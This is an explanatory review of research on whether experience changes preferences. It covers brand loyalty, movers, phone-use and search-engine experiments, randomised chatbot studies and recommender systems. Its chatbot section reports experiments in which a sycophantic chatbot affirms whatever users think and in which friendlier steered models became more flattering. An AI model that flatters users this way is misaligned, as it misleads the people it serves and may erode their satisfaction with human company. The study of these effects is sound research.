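In the best-known study of why shoppers repeat their choices, *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) used households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. They described the variation in tastes with a mixture of several bell curves, which can take almost any shape, including two clusters. Even after allowing for this variation, they found that households were more likely to choose a brand they had bought before. Tastes that drift by themselves did not explain this either. Discounts help to rule out drift, because a household that tries a brand only because it is discounted has not shown any special liking for it. If the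 household keeps buying the brand at the normal price, the first purchase probably had an effect.

Dubé and colleagues then compared three explanations for the effect. Buying a brand might make a household like it more, which they call loyalty. It might save the household from searching the shelf. If so, a prominent display of a rival brand should weaken the effect. Or the household might learn how good the brand is by buying it, and the effect should then shrink as the household gains experience. The data were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning. That supports a change in preference, although "loyalty" here is the explanation left after the other two were ruled out. It could include a reluctance to switch brands that has little to do with enjoying the margarine.

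Discounts are an imperfect source of variation, because a shop that cuts a brand's price may also advertise it or give it a better place on the shelf for weeks afterwards. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* (Levine and Seiler, 2022) uses hurricanes instead. Americans stock up on bottled water before a hurricane, shops appear to run out of some brands, and people buy others. Levine and Seiler followed 15,838 households affected by 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017, along with 31,676 similarly observed households elsewhere. If buying a brand created loyalty, some people should have stayed with the brand they bought in the rush, but purchases returned to their earlier pattern immediately after the hurricane.

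When Levine and Seiler fitted a standard choice model to purchases of bottled water, they found a positive effect of past choices, similar in size to earlier estimates for margarine. The effect the model implied for a hurricane was far outside the confidence interval of their own result, so a small sample does not explain why they found no effect. Since the two methods disagree about the same product, some of the inertia in earlier research may come from the models, though people may also grow more attached to margarine than to a bland product like water. Levine and Seiler tested only the effect of the most recent purchase, usually on a single shopping trip, so their data would not show a habit that takes years to form.

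### Movers

People who move to another state take years of experience with them but face new prices, shelves and advertisements. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, matched the purchases of 38,098 American households in 238 product categories to a survey of where their members had lived. For each category they took the two best-selling brands and calculated how often each household chose the first. They then placed each mover on a scale between the two states:

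relative share = (mover's share − birth state's share) / (new state's share − birth state's share)

The states' shares come from people who still lived in the state where they were born. A mover who shops like people in her birth state scores 0, and one who shops like people in her new state scores 1. Movers would score 1 at once if only current prices and availability mattered, and would stay at 0 if childhood alone determined what they bought.

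Movers closed about 60% of the gap between their old state's buying pattern and their new state's soon after moving, but took about 25 years to close 80% of it. For example, if the leading brand has 70% of purchases in a woman's old state and 50% in her new one, she would choose it 58% of the time soon after the move and 54% of the time 25 years later. After 50 years, movers still differed detectably from people born in the new state. People who moved after the age of 25 also adjusted, so childhood does not fix these preferences permanently.

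The immediate part of the adjustment reflects what changed on the day of the move, such as prices and what the shops stock. People's past experience did not change that day, so Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining 40% of the gap to it.

Most of this evidence compares different people who moved at different times, and movers may have been unusual to begin with. Only 226 households in the main comparison moved during the two years of purchase records or shortly before the survey. Those who moved in the second year had an average score of 0.09 beforehand, close to that of people who stayed, although the 95% interval extends to 0.21. Bronnenberg and colleagues also studied 52 pairs of brands in which at least one brand came out after some movers had left their birth state. If people from that state had different tastes to begin with, their origin should predict their choices between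 these brands too. It did not for people who left when at least one of the two brands was not yet on sale, which makes it more likely that contact with the brands was the cause.

Bronnenberg and colleagues summarise the process with a simple model:

y = α × μ + (1 − α) × k

Here y is the chance of choosing the leading brand, μ is its appeal given current conditions, and k is "brand capital", an average of the person's past choices that gives older years less weight. They estimate that α is 0.62 and that the influence of a year's purchases fades by 2.6% a year, halving in about 26 years.

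This slow process is compatible with the hurricane result. In the model, a 40-year-old's most recent year makes up about 4% of her brand capital. If she bought only the rival brand for a year instead of only the leading one, her chance of choosing the leading brand would fall by 0.38 × 4, or about 1.5 percentage points. One unusual purchase during a storm would have an effect too small to detect. The model is harder to reconcile with the margarine and orange juice results, where the last purchase alone seems to matter a lot.

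Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" as shorthand for willingness to pay, which includes what people have learnt about quality. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate habit from learning, past advertising or the example of other people with their data. Past experience mattered more for heavily advertised products and for those that other people see, but it also mattered for products that were neither.

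### Paying people to use their phones less

Moves are rare and people choose them. Researchers can instead pay people to change their behaviour for a while and see what happens when the payments stop. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind, run in 2020 with 1,933 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. Participants heard about the payment three weeks before it began.

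| Three-week period | Reduction in daily use compared with the unpaid group |
|---|---|
| Before the payments | 5 minutes |
| During the payments | 56 minutes |
| First period afterwards | 19 minutes |
| Second period afterwards | 12 minutes |

About a third of the reduction lasted through the first three weeks without payment, and about a fifth through the next three. Because the people who were paid were chosen at random, lasting differences between people cannot explain the result. People also did not simply switch to other phone apps, and they reported using the same services less on other devices.

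Allcott and colleagues describe habit as a stock s that grows with use x and fades over time:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ × (sₜ + xₜ)

Suppose each extra unit of stock makes people want to use the apps for λ more minutes. If we ignore the small reduction before the payments, the first result gives λρ = 19/56, or 0.34. Use in the second period after the payments depends on what remains of the old stock and on use in the first period, so 12 = 19ρ + 19 × 0.34, and ρ is about 0.29. By this calculation, a little over half of the final 12 minutes comes from the reduction in the first unpaid period, when people were already using the apps less without being paid to. But a model with two unknowns would fit any two such results, so the fit does not confirm the model. The recording also stopped after six unpaid weeks, too early to show whether the effect disappears.

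*Digital addiction*, a later summary by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), notes that habit formation could reflect learning or investment that benefits users. It adds that the experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos became so common on these platforms, so the effect may be larger or smaller now.

### Taste, skill, belief or cost

Lasting behaviour shows that the past had an effect, but neither the movers nor the phone users show which kind. Four explanations fit both.

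| Explanation | Movers | Phone users after the payments | Measurement that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | They have come to like the familiar flavour | They enjoy scrolling less | Blind tastings, or ratings of enjoyment during use |
| Skill | They know how to cook with the old brand | They have become better at filling spare time in other ways | Teach the skill to people without the experience |
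| Belief | They think the old brand is better made | They found that they missed little | Ask what people expect before and after, and inform a comparison group |
| Cost of switching | They have never bothered to try the other brand | They would have to reinstall apps they had deleted | Make everyone choose again, with equal effort for each option |

Stigler and Becker treat habit as a way to save on the cost of information, so in their view even a habit that lasts for decades need not involve a change of taste. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite older experiments in which people often could not pick out their preferred brand in a blind tasting. This counts against an acquired liking for the flavour, but someone who has moved may value the label itself because it reminds her of home. Blind tastings would miss that, so the researcher would also need to ask her about the brands' quality and see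 whether accurate information changes her choice.

Before the payments began, the phone users predicted that they would still use the apps less after the payments ended, and if anything they overestimated the reduction. This makes it unlikely that the whole effect came from an unexpected discovery about life with less Facebook. They may still have learned from the trial, because people can expect a trial to teach them something without knowing what. The apps may also have changed what they showed to people who visited less often.

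### Paying people to try another search engine

A newer experiment provides several of the missing measurements. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers, nearly all of them with Google. They asked one group to choose between Google and Bing and helped them carry out their choice, which removed most of the effort of switching. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing. They offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% did. The researchers then asked those who had switched to choose again without payment, and 33% stayed with Bing.

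People who accept $10 to switch probably care less about Google than those who refuse, so the 33% is not directly comparable with the 1.2%. Counting everyone who received the offer, about 19% switched and stayed, which is still far more than 1.2%. Because both groups had the same help in choosing, the difference points to the two weeks of experience. Ratings of Bing's quality rose by 0.6 standard deviations, which suggests many people had underestimated it.

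In another group, much of the lasting change came from inattention, so watching only their behaviour would have been misleading. Allcott and colleagues paid these people to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. Of the Google users who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked those who had stayed why, only 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

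Of the people who deliberately kept Bing after the two-week trial, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The first answer describes a change of belief. The second could mean they had learnt where to find things on the page, or had come to like what was familiar. To separate these explanations, researchers could show people results from both search engines, unnamed and in the same plain layout, before and after the two weeks. If people had only corrected a false belief about Bing, their ratings of Bing by name would rise but their ratings of its unnamed results would not. If they had come to like the kind of results Bing gives, both ratings should rise. If they had learnt their way around the page, they should find things faster on Bing's own page but rate the unnamed results as before.

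## Running a randomised experiment on preference change

In the search-engine experiment, the researchers decided at random whom to pay to try Bing. An experiment like this requires several choices, from the comparison group to the handling of people who drop out, and each affects what the result can show. Three recent chatbot experiments differ in these choices. Shi and colleagues gave people either a human or an AI listener. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people talk for four weeks to chatbots that differed in how strongly they tried to befriend users. (This experiment is separate from PRISM-X.) Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied three weeks of advice from a sycophantic chatbot, one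 that affirms whatever its users think.

### The comparison group

What an experiment measures depends on its comparison group. In two experiments with the same design, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then assigned each person a listener at random, regardless of their answer. Participants chatted by text for five minutes, knowing which kind of listener they had, and then chose a listener for their next significant emotional experience. Among the 944 people in the analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

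Going by the paper's counts, most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from people who talked to a person and wanted a person again, rather than from the AI making people more likely to want an AI. Among people who talked to the AI, the share who wanted an AI was 68% beforehand and rose by only about two points. Among those who talked to a person, it was 62% beforehand and fell by about 17 points. The wording changed between the two questions, from "another participant" to "a human stranger", which could have affected both groups' answers. A third group that answered both questions without talking to anyone would have shown how much each conversation changed people's choices.

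The 28-day study with OpenAI randomised the topic of conversation instead. It assigned people to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The share choosing an AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and by 9.5 points in the open-ended group (from 24.9% to 34.4%), but fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. The share choosing a human fell by 10.3 points in the personal group, 5.4 in the open-ended group and 1.5 in the non-personal group. Only the personal group's fall differed significantly from the non-personal group's. An automated classifier put 9.6% of the open-ended conversations under emotional support, compared with 43.1% of the personal ones, yet the preference for AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group. Frequent emotional support may therefore not be necessary for the change.

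Everyone in that study used the chatbot, so the effect of using one is unknown. If news stories would have raised the preference for AI by 5 points anyway, then personal conversations raised it by about 7 points and non-personal ones lowered it by about 6. If the news would have lowered it by 5 points, then personal conversations raised it by about 17 points and non-personal ones by about 4. The difference between the topics is 12.8 points in both cases.

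Ibrahim and colleagues had four groups. Three used chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one that presented several views without taking sides, and one that challenged users. The fourth had no chatbot. Comparing the sycophantic and neutral groups isolates the effect of affirmation. The group with no chatbot could have shown the effect of having a chatbot at all, but its members completed only the first and last surveys. They also could not have answered the main preference measure, a weekly question about the participant's assigned chatbot.

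### The baseline and the number of people

Randomisation makes groups alike on average, so researchers can fairly compare their final answers even without a baseline. But a baseline shows which group changed, as it did for the two kinds of listener, and it can make the estimate more precise. Researchers should ask the question before treatment begins and repeat it later in the same words. Asking beforehand may reveal what the study is about, though. The 28-day survey made the topic harder to guess by asking about seven situations, including entertainment and help with a task.

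The number of people needed depends on the effect size d, which is the difference between the groups in standard deviations of the outcome. With n people in each group, the standard error of that difference is √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, known as 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

n ≈ 16/d²

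Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes 64 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 400. Random error in the measure raises these numbers because it spreads out the answers without increasing the difference between the groups. The observed effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. At a reliability of 0.25, which is typical of choice tasks for risk, a true effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1, and each group needs 1,600 people.

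| Measure | Observed effect | People per group, no baseline | Adjusting for the baseline | Subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, reliability 0.61 | 0.16 | 660 | 410 | 510 |
| Choice task, reliability 0.25 | 0.10 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 2,400 |

Adjusting for the baseline means including it in a regression, which multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the baseline and final scores. Subtracting the baseline from the final score multiplies the number needed by 2(1 − r). The table assumes a study short enough for r to equal the reliability. With a noisy choice task, subtraction needs more people than having no baseline, because the difference contains the errors in both scores.

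Small subgroups can determine the size of the whole study. Shi and colleagues wanted to detect an effect of 0.5 even among people who had asked for a human listener, whom they expected to be a quarter of participants. Random assignment would split this quarter in two, so each of the smallest groups would contain an eighth of participants. To get 64 people in each, they needed 8 × 64 = 512 participants. They also needed 256 people to serve as the human listeners, and after allowing for mishaps they aimed for 850 people in all.

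An effect of 0.5 is too much to expect in many studies. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, the main effects were about 0.2, and each of the four groups had around 340 people if they were equal in size. That is slightly fewer than the formula requires, although repeated weekly answers average out some of the error. When a study has barely enough people, statistically significant results tend to overstate the true effect.

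### The dose

If researchers only instruct a chatbot to be cold, users can ask it to be friendlier, and then they no longer get the style they were randomly assigned. Kirk and colleagues avoided this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activity while it writes. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at 1 it expressed emotions and took a strong interest in the user. When simulated users asked for a different style, models that had only been given instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

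Kirk and colleagues tested five doses, so they could see how responses varied with dose. Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a multiplier of 0.5 and were lower at 1, so an experiment that compared only 0 and 1 would have understated how much the chatbot's manner can matter. Raising the multiplier made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

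The number of conversations is another kind of dose. In the main trial, 1,996 British adults had at least one conversation, and most talked to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks. A second trial gave 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again about a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's friendliness within each trial but did not randomise which trial people joined, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than differences within them.

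### The outcome and the delay

The table gives the main results, including several nulls. Kirk and colleagues' comparison is between the two friendly settings and the two cold ones.

| Experiment | Treatment | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Five minutes with AI or a human | Would choose AI next time | 70.1% against 45.5% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks, friendly or cold AI | Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 on a 100-point scale |
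| Kirk and colleagues | One session, friendly or cold AI | The same, about a month later | +1.3, not significant |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks, friendly or cold AI | Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks, sycophantic or neutral AI | Inclination to ask AI rather than close people for advice | +0.37 on a seven-point scale |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks, sycophantic or neutral AI | Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.19 on a seven-point scale |
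| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks, sycophantic or neutral AI | Time spent with others | −0.03 standard deviations, not significant |

Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants about their own assigned chatbot, so the two groups were judging different products. People whose tastes never change will still turn more readily to a chatbot they find pleasant than to one they find dull, so the difference of 0.37 points could arise without a change in what anybody values. Asking both groups about the same chatbot would be a better test. In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Many people may therefore like this style from the start.

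The question about social interactions is more useful here, because both groups were judging the people in their lives. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with these interactions but spent as much time with others. They may have come to value company less, or they may have recalibrated and rated their friends by a higher standard. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them. But with about 340 people per group, these results don't rule out effects of up to roughly 0.15 standard deviations in either direction.

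Kirk and colleagues also measured whether participants would give up time for the chatbot. At the end of the study, people on a fixed wage could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Of those who finished, 44% said goodbye, but the rate did not differ significantly between the friendly and cold settings. Some of these goodbyes may also not have expressed much fondness. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings. A more direct measure would be to let people choose a human or an AI listener for another conversation and then give them the one they chose.

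Researchers must also decide how long to wait before measuring the outcome. Shi and colleagues asked about future choices right after the five-minute chat, and the three studies that lasted weeks measured preferences during the treatment or at its end. Only Kirk and colleagues' single-session trial measured a preference after a delay, and it found no significant effect of friendliness about a month later. We therefore don't know whether the effects of several weeks of conversation last. A follow-up three months later would help, but people who came to like the chatbot may keep using it in the meantime. The follow-up would then measure the effects of both the study and everything they did afterwards, so researchers should also record later use.

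### Changed taste or learning

Each result could reflect a change of taste, or people may have learnt what an unfamiliar option was like. Shi and colleagues' short experiments provide clear evidence of learning. After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had before, and rated it 0.52 points higher for being non-judgmental. People who had wanted a human ended up rating the AI's support as highly as people who had wanted the AI rated it at the start. People who talked to a human found them 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. Five minutes is a short time for tastes to change, and learning could account for the whole difference in later choices.

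People who had asked for the AI also enjoyed talking to it more than people who had asked for a human did, although its replies to both groups scored equally on an automated rating of empathy. This suggests that people differed in their tastes or expectations before the conversation, but it does not show that either changed.

Shi and colleagues analysed the conversations between people and the chatbot in the 28-day study. The odds that someone chose AI at the end nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how often the chatbot validated their feelings. But the researchers didn't randomise the amount of validation, and people who already like confiding in a chatbot probably elicit more of it. Comparing participants by prior experience is one way to look for signs that preferences changed because people learned what the chatbot was like. About 47% of participants were already using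 ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. If their preferences changed as much as those of newcomers, unfamiliarity with the chatbot would be a less likely explanation, though even a frequent user may never have told it about a personal problem.

Kirk and colleagues' results are harder to explain by learning alone. In the first session, people rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the friendly chatbots were more interested in AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the split between "liking" and "wanting" studied in addiction, where people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. If people had simply learnt that a friendly chatbot was good company, we might have expected their enjoyment to last.

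Other explanations are possible, however. The evidence that wanting grew over time comes mostly from a weekly question about how sad people were that their conversations had finished for the week. Sadness rose most in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so the question no longer meant the same thing. Beliefs changed too. Compared with users of the cold chatbots, users of the friendly ones rated theirs 14.5 points higher on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and gave answers 4.9 points closer to the view that AI is really conscious. Someone who has always valued the company of beings with feelings may seek out a chatbot because she now thinks it has feelings. The cold chatbots may also have put people off AI companionship, which would create a gap between the groups even if the friendly ones had no effect.

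In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted. We would expect this if people soon learnt what their chatbot was like, but a preference can also form quickly.

### Why adjusting for beliefs does not settle it

Comparing people in the two groups who hold the same beliefs after treatment, and attributing any remaining difference to taste, can give the wrong answer even in a randomised experiment. This method is a form of mediation analysis, which tries to divide an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here beliefs, and a part that doesn't. A made-up example shows how it can fail.

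Suppose half of the participants are warm towards machines and half are cool, but the researcher hasn't measured who is which. Without a conversation, only the warm people expect a chatbot to help them. After a conversation, everyone does. A person's inclination to use the chatbot is a sum of points: 3 if she is warm towards machines, 2 if she expects help, and 1 if she has had the conversation, which gives people a taste for the chatbot.

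| | Warm people | Cool people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Conversation | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4.5 |

The conversation raises the average by 2 points, one through beliefs and one through taste. Now the researcher compares only people who expect help. Everyone in the conversation group expects it, and their average is 4.5. In the other group only the warm people expect it, and their average is 5. The researcher finds an effect of −0.5 and concludes that the conversation reduced people's taste for chatbots, when it actually raised it by 1 point. Randomisation made the two groups equally warm, but the conversation changed who expected help, so selecting people by that belief made the groups unequal again. Adjusting for beliefs measured before the treatment does not cause this problem.

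Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the effect on where people would seek advice, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and positive mood for 34%. These shares add up to 141%, so they can't simply be separate parts of the effect. People who already liked talking to chatbots may have felt more understood, rated the conversations as more helpful and been readier to ask for advice. Randomly assigning the chatbots does not remove that confounder, because the researchers did not randomly assign these feelings.

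If a survey measures beliefs only roughly, adjusting for the answers removes only part of the effect of beliefs, and the rest will look like taste. Liking something can also change what people believe about it. For example, someone who has come to enjoy a chatbot may start to describe its advice as good.

### A separate information treatment

Researchers can instead change beliefs at random, separately from experience. Half of the participants would talk with the chatbot and half would not. Some people in each group, a randomly chosen half, would also receive accurate information about what such conversations are like, such as sample replies and the ratings that earlier users gave before and after their own conversations. This makes four groups, and the invented figures below show the percentage of each that would choose an AI listener.

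| | No conversation | Conversation | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Information, if conversation only teaches | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Information, if conversation also changes tastes | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The example assumes that the information alone brings people's beliefs to the level they would reach through a conversation. If learning explains everything, adding the conversation should then have no further effect. If it still adds 10 points, something other than those beliefs must have changed. Researchers should measure beliefs in all four groups to check the assumption. If the information raised the rating of AI support by only half a point, compared with the 1.07 points in Shi and colleagues' experiments, people could still learn more from the conversation.

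A remaining effect would still not prove that tastes had changed. People may need to try something to find out how it feels, and they can't learn from a leaflet whether they will be embarrassed to confide in a machine. The information could also change more than beliefs about quality, for example by making it seem normal to talk to a chatbot about grief. But the comparison avoids the problem in the mediation example, because researchers assign the information at random.

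In this design, the researcher estimates the effect of the conversation with and without the information, then compares the two. The standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many participants. For an effect of 0.2, the total rises from 800 to 3,200.

### Answers given to please the researcher

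Someone whom researchers have asked to confide in a chatbot for a month may guess that they hope she'll come to like it, and answer accordingly. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, explain why randomisation does not remove it:

observed effect = true effect + demand effect in the treated group − demand effect in the comparison group

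The last two terms cancel only if both groups feel the same pressure. People who discussed their feelings with ChatGPT probably had a clearer idea of what the researchers were looking for than people who discussed non-personal topics.

De Quidt and colleagues measured how far such pressure could move answers by deliberately applying it. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, they told some participants that they expected them to do more of something, such as investing or giving money away, than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. Answers under these two weak hints differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers instead told people that they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less than normal, the difference rose to 0.6 standard deviations. The pressure affected hypothetical choices about as much as choices with real money.

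Researchers can use these hints to put bounds on a treatment effect. The lower bound compares treated people who were told that the researchers expected a lower response with untreated people who were told that the researchers expected a higher one. The upper bound reverses the hints. The bounds hold if the hints are at least as strong as the pressure already present and people generally comply with them. De Quidt and colleagues gave the same people a task with and without a strong hint. About 65% changed their responses in the requested direction, 30% did not change them and 5% changed them in the opposite direction.

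Suppose a chatbot study finds an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and hints shift answers in each group as much as they did on the average task in these experiments. If hints shift answers equally in both directions, the weak ones give bounds of 0.07 and 0.33, so the effect remains positive. The strong ones give bounds of −0.4 and 0.8. Shi and colleagues' gap between 70.1% and 45.5% is about half a standard deviation, so its lower bound would also be positive with the weak hints but not with the strong ones. None of these tasks concerned chatbots, so researchers should measure sensitivity to hints with their own questions. They can do this with little extra work by repeating a question at the end of the survey with a hint attached.

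*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could change a study's conclusion by giving participants strong hints. The researchers gave opposite hints to the two groups in four well-known comparisons, using students and two online panels. The hints never eliminated or reversed a real effect, but in the larger online samples they produced a significant difference in a case where there should have been none. The chatbot experiments also recruited participants online, and the longer ones found small effects, so demand effects could matter more in those than in experiments that found large effects.

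A World Bank blog post on impact evaluation describes typical ways to deal with such answers. These include having different people run the survey at a different time from the programme, and trying to measure objective outcomes or actions. In a chatbot study, a different research team could ask about sources of support a few weeks later, in a survey that also covers other subjects. Even so, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may talk differently from ordinary users. In the latest review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that their likely impact is limited.

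### People who drop out

Random assignment balances the groups at the start, but they can become unbalanced if people leave or researchers exclude them for something the treatment affected. In their short experiments, Shi and colleagues excluded 23% of the people in the human condition and 11% of those in the AI condition after assignment, because a partner left, there was technical trouble, or one of the two people sent fewer than three messages. Someone who finds a human listener cold may stop typing, and excluding her makes the human condition look better than it was.

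We can check how much these exclusions could matter by assuming the worst. Suppose everyone excluded from the AI condition would have chosen a human next time, and everyone excluded from the human condition would have chosen an AI. If people sharing their experiences were excluded at the same rate as listeners, the figures of 70.1% and 45.5% would become about 62% and 58%, leaving the AI group only slightly ahead. This check doesn't cover another departure from random assignment. People who waited more than three minutes for a human partner switched to the AI before learning which listener they would have, so the time of day could have affected which listener people got.

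In the 28-day study, only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey remained in the analysis. Shi and colleagues planned the exclusions in advance, but many depended on how people behaved after assignment. They excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little. If about half of each topic group was missing, the result would reverse in the worst case, with 22% of the personal group and 58% of the non-personal group choosing AI at the end. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but with this many people missing, the result depends on an assumption about how they would have answered.

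The longer experiments by the other two teams kept more participants. About 91% of those who began Kirk and colleagues' month of conversations reached the final session, and dropout did not differ by treatment. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 84% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions. To keep the groups comparable, researchers can pay people to answer the final survey even if they have stopped talking to the chatbot, and count everyone in the group they were assigned to. This estimates the effect of asking people to use a chatbot. If many of them stop, that effect will usually be smaller than the effect of using it.

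## Separating a changed user from a changed algorithm

In the chatbot experiments, researchers decided what each group would experience. On a video platform or in an online shop, a recommender system selects what each person sees and adjusts the selection based on how they respond. A record of clicks therefore depends on both what a user likes and what the system has shown them.

Suppose a woman scrolls through 100 videos a day, and crime goes from 20% to 40% of her feed.

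| | Crime videos shown | Click rate | Clicks on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| After | 40 | 10% | 4 |

Suppose a recommender shows a user the same number of videos as before but raises the share about crime from 20% to 40%. If she still clicks on one in ten videos of every kind, her clicks on crime double, and crime goes from 20% to 40% of all her clicks. The change in exposure can explain the whole rise, but someone who sees only the clicks will think her interest in crime has doubled.

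Dividing clicks by exposure is a good start, but the click rate also depends on which crime videos the system picks. Suppose she clicks on 15% of videos about unsolved murders and 5% of courtroom videos, so an even mix gives 10%. If the system drops the courtroom videos, her click rate will rise to 15% although her tastes are the same. Her tastes can also change while her click rate stays the same. If the first 20 videos were the best matches for her, the next 20 will probably suit her less. With her old tastes she might click on 6% of those, which would bring her overall rate down to 8%. If it stays at 10%, she may have come to like crime videos more.

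### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign that backfired. One of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these reminders between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treated users and 2% of the control group received a reminder.

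During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. The average user receives about 400 videos a day, so the boost changed at most one of the about 3,200 videos that user received over the eight days. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the following week and 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically significant.

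Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had learned about demand that already existed. In their model, θ is how much a user really likes a kind of content, and m is the recommender's estimate of it. If m is too low, the system rarely shows that content, so the user has few chances to respond to it and the estimate stays too low. New responses change the estimate to

new m = (1 − ω) × m + ω × θ

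Here ω is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the responses are more informative. Because updating uses resources, the system changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Suppose θ is 0.9, m is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. If ordinary use gives an ω of 0.2, the estimate moves by 0.08 and the feed doesn't change. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, and the system starts to show more of what the user liked all along and continues to do so after the boost ends.

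In the model, a brief campaign could have lasting effects on people whose tastes never change. But θ is fixed by assumption, so the model can't be used to test whether tastes changed too.

### Did the users change as well?

The treated group's feed did change. The table gives averages for some of the 38 categories over the eight weeks after the campaign.

| Category | Share of feed, control | Share of feed, treated | Share of shown videos played, control | Share of shown videos played, treated |
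|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | 4.07% | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| Sports | 1.83% | 1.85% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Celebrities | 2.03% | 2.04% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Cars | 2.33% | 2.29% | 25.4% | 25.5% |

Categories gained more if, before the campaign, they had often appeared in the feeds of people with a strong interest in celebrities. We would expect this if the recommender had revised its estimates of what people like. But a recommender also responds when tastes change. If the campaign had somehow led people to enjoy games more, they would have played more of the gaming videos they saw, and the recommender would have shown them more of those videos. The celebrity category itself hardly gained, which is evidence against the theory that the recommender had detected unmet demand for celebrities.

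The time of day may also matter, because the system uses it to score videos. Treated users spent more time on the app at night, when people may watch more gaming videos and fewer about cars. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would show how much of the shift the time of day explains.

Treated users also played a slightly larger share of the videos they saw in almost every category, so the mix of categories in the feed cannot explain the whole rise in use. Luo and colleagues reason that if the reminders had worked like advertisements for celebrities, this share should have risen most in categories related to celebrities, but they found no significant link. They conclude that the recommender probably also got better at picking videos within each category, as in the example of murders and courtrooms. But the share would also have risen across categories if people had started to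 enjoy short videos more in general.

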